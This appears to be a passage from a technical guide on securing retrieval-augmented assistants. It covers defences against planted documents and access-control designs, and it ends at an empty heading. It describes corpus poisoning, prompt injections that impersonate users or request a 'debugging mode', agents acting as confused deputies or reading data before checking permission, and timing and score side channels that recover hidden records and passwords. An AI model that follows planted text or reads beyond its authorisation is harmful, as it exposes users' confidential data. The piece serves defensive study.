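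The method in *ShieldRAG* searches for more evidence before producing a final answer. It first removes chunks that share unusually few or many words with the question, since a very high overlap may mean somebody copied the question into the text. The model answers from each remaining chunk separately. It then rewrites the question around each candidate answer, and the system searches again, leaving out the chunks that produced the candidates. For the refund question, one new search might look for a 30-day refund period and another for a 90-day one. The model selects the well-supported statements from these results, writes down relevant information from its training, and combines the two in a final answer.

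This takes nine model calls on average and nearly five times as long as an undefended system. The researchers tested it with 100 questions from each of three datasets and mixed three kinds of attack. These are the attack success rates on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and five retrieved chunks:

| Planted documents per question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33% | 50% | 64% | 78% | 88% |
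| RobustRAG | 22% | 28% | 43% | 73% | 84% |
| *ShieldRAG* | 9% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |

In a separate run, an attacker who knew the word-overlap thresholds rewrote the planted documents to pass them. With up to ten rewrites per question, the success rate rose from 20% to 27%. The researchers didn't test an attacker who also prepared documents for the second search. They also planted at most five documents per question, the number the first search returns, so an attacker who planted ten might have enough left over for the second.

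The results also depend on what the model already knows. GPT-4o answered 90% of the Natural Questions sample correctly with no documents and 82% with an unpoisoned corpus, so a defence that consults the model's own knowledge has a large advantage on such questions. In one of the paper's examples, the second search finds nothing relevant about how many seasons a television series had, and the correct answer comes entirely from the model's memory. A model has no such memory of a private company's refund period, so the company should expect less protection than these figures suggest and test any such defence on questions that only its own documents can answer.

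### When the majority is out of date

Suppose a company shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 last month. One new wiki page has the right figure, but the search also returns four older pages and tickets that mention 30 days. Nobody has attacked the system, and every source was correct when it was written.

A vote favors 30 days by four to one. The margin of three is enough for a valid certificate that no single planted chunk could change the result, but 30 days is the wrong answer.

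Leaving out one chunk at a time may be worse. If the model bases its answer on the new page, perhaps because the page mentions the change, removing that page switches the answer from 14 days to 30. Removing any other chunk doesn't change the answer. The new page therefore gets the highest score, and the system discards the only correct source.

The grouping filter might delete the four old sources and leave the new page, and the answer would be right. But it would do the same if the four sources were current and the fifth were planted. A second search would probably find more old tickets.

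In both situations, one source contradicts four others, and the text alone may not show whether that source is an update or a forgery. The system needs information about the sources, such as which page is the official policy and which pages it replaces. When an employee publishes the new page, the company can record this information and remove the old pages from the index. The old tickets are harder to remove because they are a true record of what customers were told, but the company can keep them out of searches about current policy.

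Dates help only if they come from the company's own systems. According to *ShieldRAG*, an existing attack called One Shot Dominance adds recent dates and claims of institutional backing to a planted document to make it more convincing. A model that simply goes by the most recent date in the text would be easy to fool.

ReliabilityRAG's approach allows a system to prefer official sources, which would let one policy page outweigh four tickets. This would also give more influence over the answer to anyone who can edit that page, including the engineer with a grudge. If the system can't resolve a conflict, it can show the support agent both figures with their sources and dates, since a person can often tell at a glance which one is current.

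### Tracing a bad answer

Some planted text will get through, so the company also needs a way to find it after somebody reports a wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method that traces an answer to a span of text within a chunk. This helps when an attacker has added one false sentence to an otherwise useful page.

The method depends on records made before anything goes wrong. For every question, the system logs the answer, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, where each chunk began and ended, and the exact text in the prompt. The log needs the exact text because someone may later edit the page, or the pipeline may split it into different chunks.

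When a user reports an answer, the program examines only the text that was in that prompt. It removes suspicious spans one at a time and reruns the model with everything else unchanged. If the wrong answer disappears when a span is removed, that span probably caused it. This resembles the leave-one-out defence, but the program does the extra work only for reported answers. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works with rented models. Cui and Liu tested it with five kinds of attack and six language models. They report that, of the methods they compared, it struck the best balance between finding the text responsible and wrongly flagging legitimate text.

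RAGForensics, an earlier method, has a language model examine the suspect documents, and an investigator has to tell it which wrong answer to look for. When Chen and colleagues re-created it for comparison with TRACE, it detected 85 to 99% of the poisoned cases, depending on the model and dataset, and took 5 to 17 seconds per question.

Both methods therefore depend on somebody noticing a wrong answer. A customer who receives a refund after 80 days is unlikely to complain, and the support agent may have no reason to doubt the assistant. The company could find such errors sooner by regularly asking the assistant questions with known answers. Tracing is harder when several chunks support the same false claim, because hiding one leaves the others in place. The investigator has to hide them in groups.

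Once the company finds the text, it has to correct or block the original ticket in the support system, because otherwise the next ingestion run will bring the text back into the index. It then has to delete every chunk made from the ticket, including overlapping chunks that contain the same sentence. It also has to check anything the assistant derived from the ticket, such as the weekly summary on the wiki, and look for other documents from the same account.

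Deleting a whole chunk is quick but may remove the only correct statement on another subject. Removing just the false span keeps the rest of the chunk, but requires confidence that the trace found all the false text. Quarantining the whole document while someone checks it is safer than either, if the company can do without the document for a day.

Finally, the company should rerun the original search as well as the saved prompt. If the attacker planted ten documents and the system retrieves five, then after those five are deleted, the search will return the other five.

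## How does a system retrieve only what the asker may read?

A filter for planted text won't stop a curious engineer from seeing genuine salary records, and the retriever ranks those records highly because they are relevant to the question.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorisation, and close it by adding a second condition to the search. For a question q from user u, the system should return only

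{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where D is the corpus, θ is a minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. Suppose θ is 0.7, a colleague's salary record scores 0.93 for the engineer's question, and a wiki page on pay bands scores 0.81. The policy denies the engineer the record, so the search returns only the wiki page. If a personnel officer asks the same question, it returns both.

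### Roles, attributes and relationships

Companies usually write the policy P in one of three ways. One is role-based access control, which gives permissions to jobs. For example, a company creates the role of personnel officer, lets that role read salary records, and assigns it to three employees. When one of them leaves the department, an administrator takes the role away from that employee without editing any documents. The company needs more roles when access depends on more than a job title. If each officer handles the staff of one country, it needs a separate role for every country.

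Attribute-based access control compares properties of the user with properties of the document. One rule can then cover all the countries by letting personnel officers read records whose country matches their own. OGX, the open-source system that Arceo and Narsing present, works this way. By default, users may read what they own and anything whose access attributes match their role, team, project or namespace.

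Relationship-based access control follows links between people and things. Suppose the engineer joins a hiring panel. The panel handles a vacancy, and a CV belongs to that vacancy, so the engineer may read the CV. When the panel finishes, removing the engineer's link to it ends access to every CV at once. Programs such as OpenFGA and SpiceDB store these links and calculate whether a user may read a document. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* shows how to connect such a program to a retrieval pipeline, and *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) does the same with SpiceDB.

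The choice affects how the search can apply the policy. A database can check a country label on millions of chunks very quickly, but it usually can't follow a chain from engineer to panel to vacancy to CV. Another program has to do that, either before the search or on its results.

### From the source system to the prompt

When the pipeline ingests a salary record, it also has to fetch the record's permissions from the personnel system and store them with the text. It then copies them to every chunk, because a long personnel file may become 40 chunks and the search treats each one separately. Text that the assistant derives from several documents, such as a summary, needs permissions too. The safest rule is to show it only to people who may read all the sources.

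When someone asks a question, the company's login system identifies them and issues a signed token. The assistant's server verifies the token and looks up the user's roles, attributes or relationships. The system then searches and filters, in an order that depends on the design, and builds the prompt from the permitted chunks.

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee depends on the login system matching each token to the right tenant (one of several customers or departments that share a system), on nobody changing a document's ownership label after ingestion, and on the database applying its filters correctly. They also assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so the design must keep forbidden text out of the prompt.

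A much weaker design puts everything in the prompt and tells the model not to reveal confidential information. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) rejects this approach: "Prompts describe intent; they do not enforce authority." The prompt would contain the salary, and the engineer could keep rephrasing the question until the model revealed it.

### Whose permission counts

The pipeline needs broad access at ingestion because it has to read every document it indexes, including personnel files. Developers often give the assistant its own account for this purpose. If the search later checks that account's permissions instead of the engineer's, P returns "permit" for every document and the filter removes nothing.

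The assistant is then a confused deputy, as in prompt injection. *AGENTCAP* (2026) points out that an agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so a planted instruction only has to redirect an agent that already has permission. The paper proposes replacing these credentials with unforgeable tokens that each allow one specific action, and having a fixed program check every action the agent proposes. In its controlled scenarios, this blocked every unauthorised action without blocking any legitimate ones.

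The user's identity also has to come from the login system, never from text in the prompt. If the model fills in the user's name when it calls the search tool, the engineer could claim to be a personnel officer, or a planted ticket could tell the model to enter an officer's name. The server should attach the identity itself, where the model can't change it. AuthZed's *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate* similarly lets the agent decide whether to search, but not whether the permission check runs.

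Sometimes the assistant's own permissions should count too. A company might decide that its general office assistant must never process personnel files, even for a personnel officer. The system can then require both P(user, d) and P(assistant, d) to be "permit", which can only narrow what the search returns.

Checking one user's permissions is enough when only that user sees the answer, but not in a shared channel, where other people see it too (Cloud Security Alliance, *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience*).

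### Before, during or after the search

A permission check can run at several points between the question and the answer.

| Method | When the check runs | Can forbidden text reach the model? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering with a list | Before the search | No | The list of permitted documents may be very long |
| Predicate pushdown | During the search | No | The database needs up-to-date labels on every chunk |
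| Post-filtering | After the search, before the prompt | No | Few or no chunks may remain |
| Answer filtering | After the model has written the answer | Yes | The filter has to recognise reworded secrets |

In one form of pre-filtering, the system gets from the permission program a list of every document the engineer may read, then searches only those. In another, called predicate pushdown, the system includes the permission condition in the database query, so the database returns only documents that meet it. Post-filtering, which OpenFGA describes as the most common approach, searches the whole index, checks each result and discards the forbidden ones. In OpenFGA's example, a search finds three documents for a user named Carl, but he may read only one of them, so the model receives only that one.

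A post-retrieval filter removes forbidden documents before the system sends anything to the model, so they never enter the context window. Writers on the subject often confuse this with answer filtering, which checks the model's finished answer. Pan (2026), in *Vector Store Access Control*, describes a filter of the first kind but calls it "security theater" on the grounds that the forbidden documents are already in the context window when the filter removes them. That criticism does apply to answer filtering. For example, a filter that looks for a colleague's exact salary will miss an answer saying that the colleague earns "a little over twice the starting salary".

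The same ambiguity affects a statistic in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that fetching first and checking afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". They take the figure from Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). According to the survey's appendix, it is the share of queries for which the search retrieved unauthorised chunks. A chunk would count even if a filter removed it before it reached the model.

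The appendix gives rates of 41.3% and 29.5% for forbidden content in the answers, which Namboothiri detected by matching keywords. A working post-filter would leave the model no forbidden text to repeat, so these leaks probably come from setups where the model did read it. All three rates fell to zero with authorisation-first retrieval, which Namboothiri defines as using permissions to decide which documents the search may consider. The 86.1% is a good reason to check permissions, but it isn't evidence that a post-filter leaks when it runs before the prompt is built.

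One argument for pushdown is that developers may forget to filter results. An assistant may search the index from a dozen places in its code, and a filter missing from any one of them exposes the whole index. Some databases offer row-level security, a rule stored in the database that applies to every query from the application, so protection no longer depends on every developer remembering the filter. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which such a rule reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only about two queries.

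### When the filter leaves nothing

Post-filtering retrieves the n most relevant chunks in the whole corpus, then removes those the user may not read. This keeps forbidden text from the model, but it can also leave the user without an answer. The user needs the k most relevant chunks among those they may read, and post-filtering returns all k only if at least k of the n retrieved chunks are permitted.

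Let p be the share of the corpus that a user may read, and suppose for now that permission has nothing to do with relevance. The n results then contain np permitted chunks on average, and the chance that they contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 25 results:

| Share the user may read | Permitted chunks among 25, on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 7% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.2% | 0.05 | 95% |

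Most of the company's staff can read the wiki and all the tickets, so post-filtering removes few of their results. The 1% row would apply to a software firm that hosts assistants for 100 equal-sized client companies in one shared index. A client's employee who asks about refunds would get no usable chunk 78% of the time, even though the client's refund policy is in the index. The assistant might then report that no such policy exists, or make one up.

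Fetching more results helps, but the system may need to fetch hundreds. If the asker may read only 1% of the chunks, the system has to fetch 299 for a 95% chance of getting at least one permitted chunk, and about 915 for a 95% chance of getting at least five.

The assumption that permission is unrelated to relevance is sometimes roughly right. For example, all 100 clients probably have similar refund pages. If the employee instead asks about a product that only their own company sells, they may read most of the relevant chunks, and post-filtering will work well. But when the engineer asks about pay, nearly all of the most relevant chunks are forbidden. A post-filter might discard all 25 and miss the permitted wiki page on pay bands, which ranks 30th.

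*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of assistants that store notes about several people, tested post-filtering in an easy case. The post-filter examined the top 20 items, and each test had only eight distracting ones, so the filter never ran out of candidates. It found exactly as many of the relevant permitted items as a search that checked permissions first. Searching without checking permissions put forbidden items in 82% of contexts and found fewer of the items the user was entitled to, because the forbidden ones took up places in the results.

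Predicate pushdown avoids the problem in principle, because the search ranks only chunks the asker may read. A company should still test it on its own database, because large indexes find near neighbours approximately, and some databases accept a permission condition but apply it only after the index has chosen its candidates, which is post-filtering.

### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested OGX on an invented company with three tenants: finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents, with some overlap in subject. They ran 300 ordinary questions and 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Adding a permission check reduced the share of probes that returned at least one forbidden chunk from 98–100% to zero.

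Finding no leaks in 300 probes would alone rule out only leak rates above about 1%. The design provides a stronger argument because a fixed rule gives the same result every time for the same user and label. If the four assumptions hold, the search can't return another tenant's chunk, whatever the question. This guarantee doesn't cover anything the model learned in training, or side channels such as response times.

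The rate without a check was high partly because each probe asked for a document the user wasn't allowed to see. Liu and colleagues list another study, by Nutakki, in which an unprotected system exposed unauthorised text in only 3.84% of cases. An unprotected assistant's leak rate depends mainly on what people ask and how much of the relevant text they aren't allowed to read, so a company can't estimate its own risk from either figure.

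The researchers also tried 90 questions containing prompt injections, such as a claim to be someone else or a request to enter a debugging mode. Without the permission check, between 62% and 80% of them retrieved another tenant's data, and with it none did. The injections probably contributed nothing, since the plain probes had leaked more often. Arceo and Narsing attribute the leaks to ordinary ranking by relevance. The check doesn't depend on the wording of the question, so the injections couldn't get around it.

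The check worked equally well whether the user's own program or the server ran the sequence of searches and model calls. Arceo and Narsing still recommend the server, because a user who controls the program can make it skip the check. The check added about 19 milliseconds, most of it spent contacting the login server, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. Moving the whole sequence to the server added about three seconds per question, though displaying the answer as the model writes it would hide some of that delay.

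The test database, sqlite-vec, doesn't support predicate pushdown, so OGX first checked whether the user could search a collection, then filtered individual chunks after the search. The paper is therefore better evidence that post-filtering can eliminate leakage than that pushdown does, though Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence for pushdown.

In a separate experiment, Arceo and Narsing measured how post-filtering affects recall, here the share of the relevant permitted chunks that appeared in the top five. Recall fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000, even though the system fetched five times as many results as it needed.

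Each of these recall figures is exactly 100 divided by the number of chunks. Real documents would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, but we would expect it if one tenant's text stayed the same size while unrelated tenants' text grew. Post-filtering can scale this badly in that situation, but a company whose staff mostly ask about their own work should lose much less recall. The paper states that databases with pushdown keep recall at 1.000 at every size, but it gives measurements only for sqlite-vec.

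### Letting a model decide

All these methods need a label or a link for each document, and companies often have thousands of documents that nobody has classified. A language model could instead judge whether a request suits the user's job. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this with plain-English descriptions of each role. The model reads the question, decides which roles might reasonably ask it, and refuses if the user's role isn't among them. It also checks the finished answer in a similar way.

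The test used 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each restricted to certain kinds of character, and 389 questions, including 261 that the system should refuse. ARBITER made the right decision 85% of the time with the best of four small open models, compared with 91% for a fixed filter that matched the user's role against each document's label.

The most important error here is letting through a forbidden request, which accuracy does not measure separately. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 9% of the forbidden requests and the fixed filter about 2%. Both also refused roughly a quarter of the legitimate ones.

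The fixed filter's errors occurred when the search missed a permitted document or when the model described a forbidden spell from its training data, since the game's rules are public. The permission rule itself didn't cause them. A private company's salaries aren't in a model's training data, so a fixed filter should leak less there than it did in this test. The researchers didn't measure ARBITER's delay, but each question requires several calls to a model.

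A model that sees only the question also has to allow or refuse every document the question could lead to. For example, "How does the company decide what engineers earn?" could lead to the public page on pay bands or to a confidential review of individual salaries. Liu and colleagues describe a related filter that stops confidential questions from reaching outside models. It caught 99% of them in the main test but only 74% when the questions left out the project's name.

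Newer models judge access better. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes 12 tasks in which an agent must establish that it has permission before it reads something. GPT-6.2 Astra read too early in 13.9% of its runs on these tasks, and in none when the researchers gave it a general checklist to follow. That is a large improvement from a simple instruction, but 12 tasks are too few to show that the error rate is close to zero, and a fixed rule works without a checklist.

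A model can still be useful alongside fixed rules if it can only reduce access. It could suggest labels for old documents, which the system would keep closed until an employee confirmed the labels. It could also withhold a chunk that the rules allow but that looks out of place. Its mistakes might leave a user without an answer, but they would not reveal a secret. Mouzouni's *Context Kubernetes*, another system in the survey by Liu and colleagues, sent questions to the right source only 63 to 75% of the time, yet none of the 200 test queries returned an unauthorised result.

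### When permissions change quickly

Predicate pushdown relies on copies of the permissions, which can go out of date. Suppose that at noon the company restricts a wiki page about a planned takeover, but the pipeline updates its permission labels only at night. The database will list the page as open to all staff until that night's update. A post-filter that checks permissions in the wiki itself would block the page as soon as it was restricted.

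The trade site NHIMG recommends post-filtering for this reason. It overstates the case by calling a live check after retrieval "the only reliable way" to avoid leaking restricted data, because a pre-filter can also be current if it requests a fresh list of permitted documents for each question. But an employee may have access to hundreds of thousands of documents, and producing that list every time can be slow. Checking 25 search results takes much less work, and OpenFGA can check them all in a single request.

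How soon a copied access label goes out of date depends on whether it lists roles or people. If a salary record's label says "personnel officers" and the server looks up each user's role when they ask a question, an officer who changes jobs loses access immediately. If the label lists the officers by name, that officer keeps access until the label is next updated.

The two methods also work well together. The database can use pushdown for labels that rarely change, such as the tenant or department, and a live check can then filter the results. If 95% of the results are still permitted, about 24 of 25 survive, so the recall problem almost disappears. But the live check can only remove chunks, so if somebody gains access to a page at noon and the database still has the old label, the search won't find the page for them until the next update, which is annoying for the user but doesn't reveal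 anything.

### When the system doesn't know

Eventually, the filter will encounter a chunk without a label, or the permission program won't respond. A system that fails open allows access in these cases, while one that fails closed denies it. Security engineers call failing closed a fail-safe default. OGX follows it by denying access unless a rule explicitly allows it.

Liu and colleagues compared failing open with failing closed on four small open models. When some permission labels were missing, the system that failed open let through 12.5% of the documents it should have withheld, and the system that failed closed let through none. Failing closed made ordinary answers slightly worse. Their overlap with the correct answer, scored from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.226 to 0.349 across the models, compared with 0.250 to 0.369 when every label was present. Failing closed doesn't help if a label is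 present but wrong.

People are also more likely to report a document wrongly hidden from them than one wrongly shown to them. An engineer who can't find a familiar wiki page will probably complain, and somebody will restore its label. An engineer who unexpectedly sees a colleague's salary may tell no one. Failing closed therefore tends to reveal missing labels, as long as the assistant tells users when the permission check has failed. If it reports only that it found nothing, a support agent may conclude that the company has no refund policy.

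## Where do permission checks still leak?

Permission checks can leak even when every label is correct. A user can sometimes learn about hidden documents from how a search behaves, or receive their contents by a route that skips the check.

### Files that too many people may open

Suppose a personnel officer wants to share a salary spreadsheet with a manager but saves it in a folder that all staff can open. Nobody notices for years because nobody has a reason to look there. The company then connects the folder to its assistant, and an engineer asks what senior engineers earn. The permission check correctly allows access because the engineer has permission to read the spreadsheet, and the assistant reports the figures.

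Security teams use the term "oversharing" for giving employees access to files they shouldn't see. The problem predates AI assistants, but finding such a file used to take luck or patience, and now it takes one question. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much that includes.

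*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit study in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Syskit and CoreView both sell tools for managing Microsoft 365, so they benefit from these concerns. A company can run a simple test by logging in as an ordinary engineer and asking the assistant about pay, layoffs and passwords.

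A nightly update limits errors from outdated permissions to a day, but some errors last indefinitely. To save work, a pipeline may re-index a document only when its text changes. Restricting a wiki page doesn't change its text, so the index keeps the old permission label. A deleted page can also stay in the index if the pipeline looks only for new and edited documents.

### Labels that no rule reads

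Some companies also mark documents that the assistant must not process for anyone, including people who may read them. In early 2026 this kind of rule failed in Copilot. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson confirming that Copilot Chat could return content from emails labelled confidential in a user's own Drafts and Sent Items folders. Administrators had set policies to exclude such emails, but a code error caused Copilot to process them anyway. The problem became known on 21 January, and Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

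Microsoft's spokesperson said the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the users had written the emails themselves. But the separate check on the assistant failed, even though the check on the user worked. This matters because confidential text entered prompts the company had meant to keep it out of, where a planted instruction could have led the assistant to misuse it.

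A label can also fail to protect a file because nobody wrote a rule for it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file may be labeled "Highly Confidential" without any Copilot rule covering that label. Bertram adds that information can still leak through citations, titles and files that users upload into a prompt, even when a rule is in place. For example, a title such as "Redundancies, March" reveals a good deal even if the document itself is withheld.

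Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test run after the error was fixed. Asked about a fictitious "Project Bunny", Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of its label. This is harmless when the user owns the email, but the same answer to someone without permission to read the document would confirm that the project exists.

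### Learning from an empty result

A database can give away the same fact without any such message. With row-level security, the permission rule determines which rows the user receives, but not necessarily the order in which the database does its work. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can run the user's own search condition over all rows first, because an index makes that fast, and then apply the permission rule to the matches. For a query Q on a table T with permission rule P, the time is roughly

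time(Q on T) + time(P on the rows that Q matched).

If no row matches the query, the database spends almost no time on permission checks. If a hidden row matches, the database has to check it before discarding it. The user gets an empty result either way, but the query takes slightly longer when a hidden row matches.

In 2023, Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison used this delay to test whether a particular value exists. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026), Espiritu and Cash showed how to recover whole records by using queries that cover a range of values or combine several conditions.

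Suppose the engineer has direct access to the database and knows that a colleague earns less than 256,000. Guessing the salary to the nearest thousand, one value at a time, would take up to 256 searches. Instead, the engineer can search for a record with the colleague's name and a salary below 128,000. The result is empty, but a delay shows that such a record exists, so the next search covers salaries below 64,000. Each search halves the range, so eight are enough (2⁸ = 256).

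Espiritu and Cash tested the method on an invented hospital database with a million patients, in which each doctor could see only one clinic's patients. Acting as a doctor who could run any read query, they recovered 99.99% of the nine-digit social security numbers in about two and a half hours. This took 40 million queries, compared with two billion to try every possible number. In another test, on 100,000 patients, they matched the numbers to postcodes and ages without error in just over an hour.

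Finding one nine-digit number takes about 30 tests, each halving the range of possible values. If each test is right 99% of the time, all 30 are right about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). At 99.9%, the figure is 97%. Other users' activity made the timings less reliable, but repeating each query four times kept accuracy at about 99.9% even when the processor was 95% busy. The attack worked best when the permission rule had to look up the doctor's clinic in another table. With a quicker rule, a single measurement on an idle server was right only 73% of the time, and eight measurements raised that to 96%.

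The remedy is to make the database apply the permission first. Espiritu and Cash built an index sorted by clinic and rewrote the permission rule so that PostgreSQL could use the index, which confined each search to the doctor's own clinic. The attacker's accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Neither change had any effect alone. This works for a simple condition such as a clinic or tenant, but not for rules too complicated to express as the first column of an index.

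### Learning from a score

Search engines have a different leak. Elasticsearch and its offshoot OpenSearch rank documents with BM25, the keyword formula used in hybrid search. To decide how rare a word is, the formula counts how many documents contain it across the whole index, including the hidden ones. With N documents, of which df contain the word, the weight is

log(1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)).

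Suppose an index holds 1,000 documents, and an engineer wants to know whether any document hidden from them mentions a takeover. The engineer adds two wiki pages, one containing only "takeover" and the other only a made-up word, and searches for each. The made-up word appears in one document and has a weight of 6.50. If "takeover" has the same weight, no other document contains it. If one hidden document does, the weight drops to 5.99, which lowers the score of the engineer's own page.

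Earlier researchers had used this leak to test whole words. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete searches, which match the beginning of a word, leak in a similar way. An attacker can test whether any hidden word begins with "t", then "ta", then "tak", dropping each prefix that has no match. This recovers words that would be too hard to guess whole, such as passwords.

Some indexes also store sequences of up to four words to make autocomplete faster. On such an index of 1,000 Enron emails, the attack recovered every sequence without error in about six hours. Joining overlapping sequences for a set of ten emails produced long, readable passages, one of which included a login name and password. The conditions favoured the attack because nobody else was changing the index and it wasn't divided among several machines.

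A search engine can close this leak by calculating weights and completing words using only the documents the user may see. Keeping a separate index for each tenant also works but takes more resources. Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to all three projects in January 2026. Espiritu works at MongoDB, a competing database company. Elastic, which makes Elasticsearch, called the findings a low priority.

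### What an assistant's user could measure

These attacks were strongest when the attacker could send any query directly to the database. Espiritu and Cash leave open whether the attacks work through an application that allows only certain queries. An ordinary RAG assistant is even more restrictive, because the user types a question in English and sees only an answer. The hospital attack ran thousands of queries a second, so the delays it measured were probably fractions of a millisecond. But a language model takes seconds to answer, and the time varies with the length of the answer.

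The scoring attack also doesn't work on search that uses only embeddings, because the cosine similarity between a question and a chunk depends only on those two texts, and hidden documents can't change it. Hybrid search does include a keyword score, and an assistant that lists its sources in ranked order might show which of two planted pages scored higher. That would be a slow and noisy way to learn one fact, and Espiritu and Cash didn't test it.

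A post-filter could give a user a simpler clue. Suppose the search fetches 25 chunks and the filter discards the forbidden ones. Most odd questions still return a few loosely related wiki pages. If a question about buying a certain competitor returns nothing, the user might guess that hidden documents took all 25 places. Checking permissions before the search removes this clue.

The risk is much greater if the assistant writes its own database queries and runs them with the user's rights, if the company lets staff query the index directly, or if an attacker takes over a program with such access. The results of Espiritu and Cash are directly relevant to a company in any of these situations.

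Some researchers have proposed building permissions into the embeddings themselves. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) examines schemes that apply a different geometric transformation to the documents under each policy. A rotation, for example, preserves the distances between chunks, so search still works for a user whose question is rotated the same way, but other users' questions no longer land near those chunks. The paper finds that this can separate policies well in normal use, but that an attacker with informative examples may still learn the transformation. In two dimensions, seeing one embedding before and after rotation is enough to calculate the angle. A scheme can therefore stop a search from returning a document and still fail to keep the stored embedding secret.

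### From a permitted chunk to a forbidden one

Other leaks require no measurements, because forbidden text reaches the prompt by a second route. Some systems add a knowledge graph that links each chunk to the people, products and other names it mentions. After an ordinary search, the system follows these links to related chunks that the search missed.

Suppose the engineer asks who maintains the billing service. The search checks permissions and returns a wiki page that names a colleague. The system then looks up the colleague in the graph, finds a linked salary record, and adds it to the prompt without checking whether the engineer is allowed to read it.

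*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) calls this a retrieval pivot and measures how often it happens. Names in such graphs have no owner, because documents from several departments may mention the same person or supplier. The table shows the results when the system checked permissions during the first search but not while following links.

| Corpus | Questions that brought in a forbidden item | Average per question |
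|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents, four tenants | 334 of 350 | 16.0 of 110 items |
| Enron emails, five departments | 139 of 200 | 7.1 of 45 items |
| Public companies' annual reports, four industries | 17 of 200 | 0.4 of 39 items |

Nobody had planted anything in these corpora. Search without the graph leaked nothing. Every leak in the full system took exactly two steps, from a chunk to a name and then from that name to another chunk. Removing the deliberately shared names from the invented corpus barely helped, because dates and sums of money also linked unrelated documents. When Thornton planted 9 to 20 chunks to create more links, every test question caused a leak, but ordinary questions had already caused leaks 95% of the time.

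The counts probably overstate the harm. An item from another department counted as forbidden even if its label was "public", and 92% of the Enron emails had that label. The main measurements also cover what entered the prompt, not what the model repeated, but in a separate test, leaked names appeared in the answers of three commercial models.

Checking the tenant and sensitivity label of everything the graph returned eliminated the leaks in all three corpora and added less than a millisecond. On the invented corpus, about half the items passed the check, five times as many as ordinary search alone had found. The names failed it because they had no tenant label. Thornton ran the check after the system had followed all the links. A stricter version that stopped at every unlabelled name would lose most of the graph's benefit, since the useful links also pass through names. Thornton suggests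 labelling each name with all the tenants that mention it, so that a search can pass through any name labelled with the user's tenant. The chunks it reaches would then be checked.

The check still depends on correct labels. Liu and colleagues cite Thornton's work as evidence that such defences remain vulnerable when 5 to 10% of labels are wrong, but Thornton's main results show no leaks with up to 5% of sensitivity labels changed at random. Thornton didn't change the tenant labels, so the test doesn't cover a salary record filed under the wrong department. A confidential page mislabelled as public should pass the check for users in its own department, so a count of zero may mean that Thornton used the altered labels to decide what counted as a leak.

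### Text made from several documents

Text that an assistant writes may also not keep the access restrictions of its sources. If the personnel officer asks for a summary of this month's pay disputes and saves it to the wiki, the summary takes on the wiki's permissions and all staff can read it. Notes that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations carry the same risk if it later searches them for somebody else.

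A cache can leak an answer even if no user saves it. To save time and money, many systems store answers and reuse them when somebody asks the same question. If the officer asks what senior engineers earn and the engineer then asks the same thing, the cache may return the officer's answer, because the system skips the search and therefore the permission check. The company can prevent this by reusing an answer only for people who are allowed to read every chunk used to produce it.

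In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, apply an equally strict rule to a more extreme case, a model that a company has trained further on its own documents. Such a model can reveal what it learned by paraphrasing it, and nobody can reliably trace which document an answer came from. They therefore propose that only people allowed to read every document in the training data may use the model.

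This rule quickly becomes restrictive. If a summary draws on ten documents, and a random 80% of staff may read each one, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, may read all ten. Real permissions overlap more than that, because the same few groups tend to have access to many documents. Bhatt and colleagues use this overlap to choose training data. They take each existing list of readers, collect every document that the whole list may read, and add anyone else who may read all of those documents. They then look for the resulting combination that best covers both documents and people. Microsoft uses an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data.

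Permissions can also change after the assistant has written a text. If the company restricts one of the ten documents tomorrow, the system has to find every summary, note and stored answer that used it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permission lists change and can be wrong, but leave both problems for later work.

### Conversations with more than one reader

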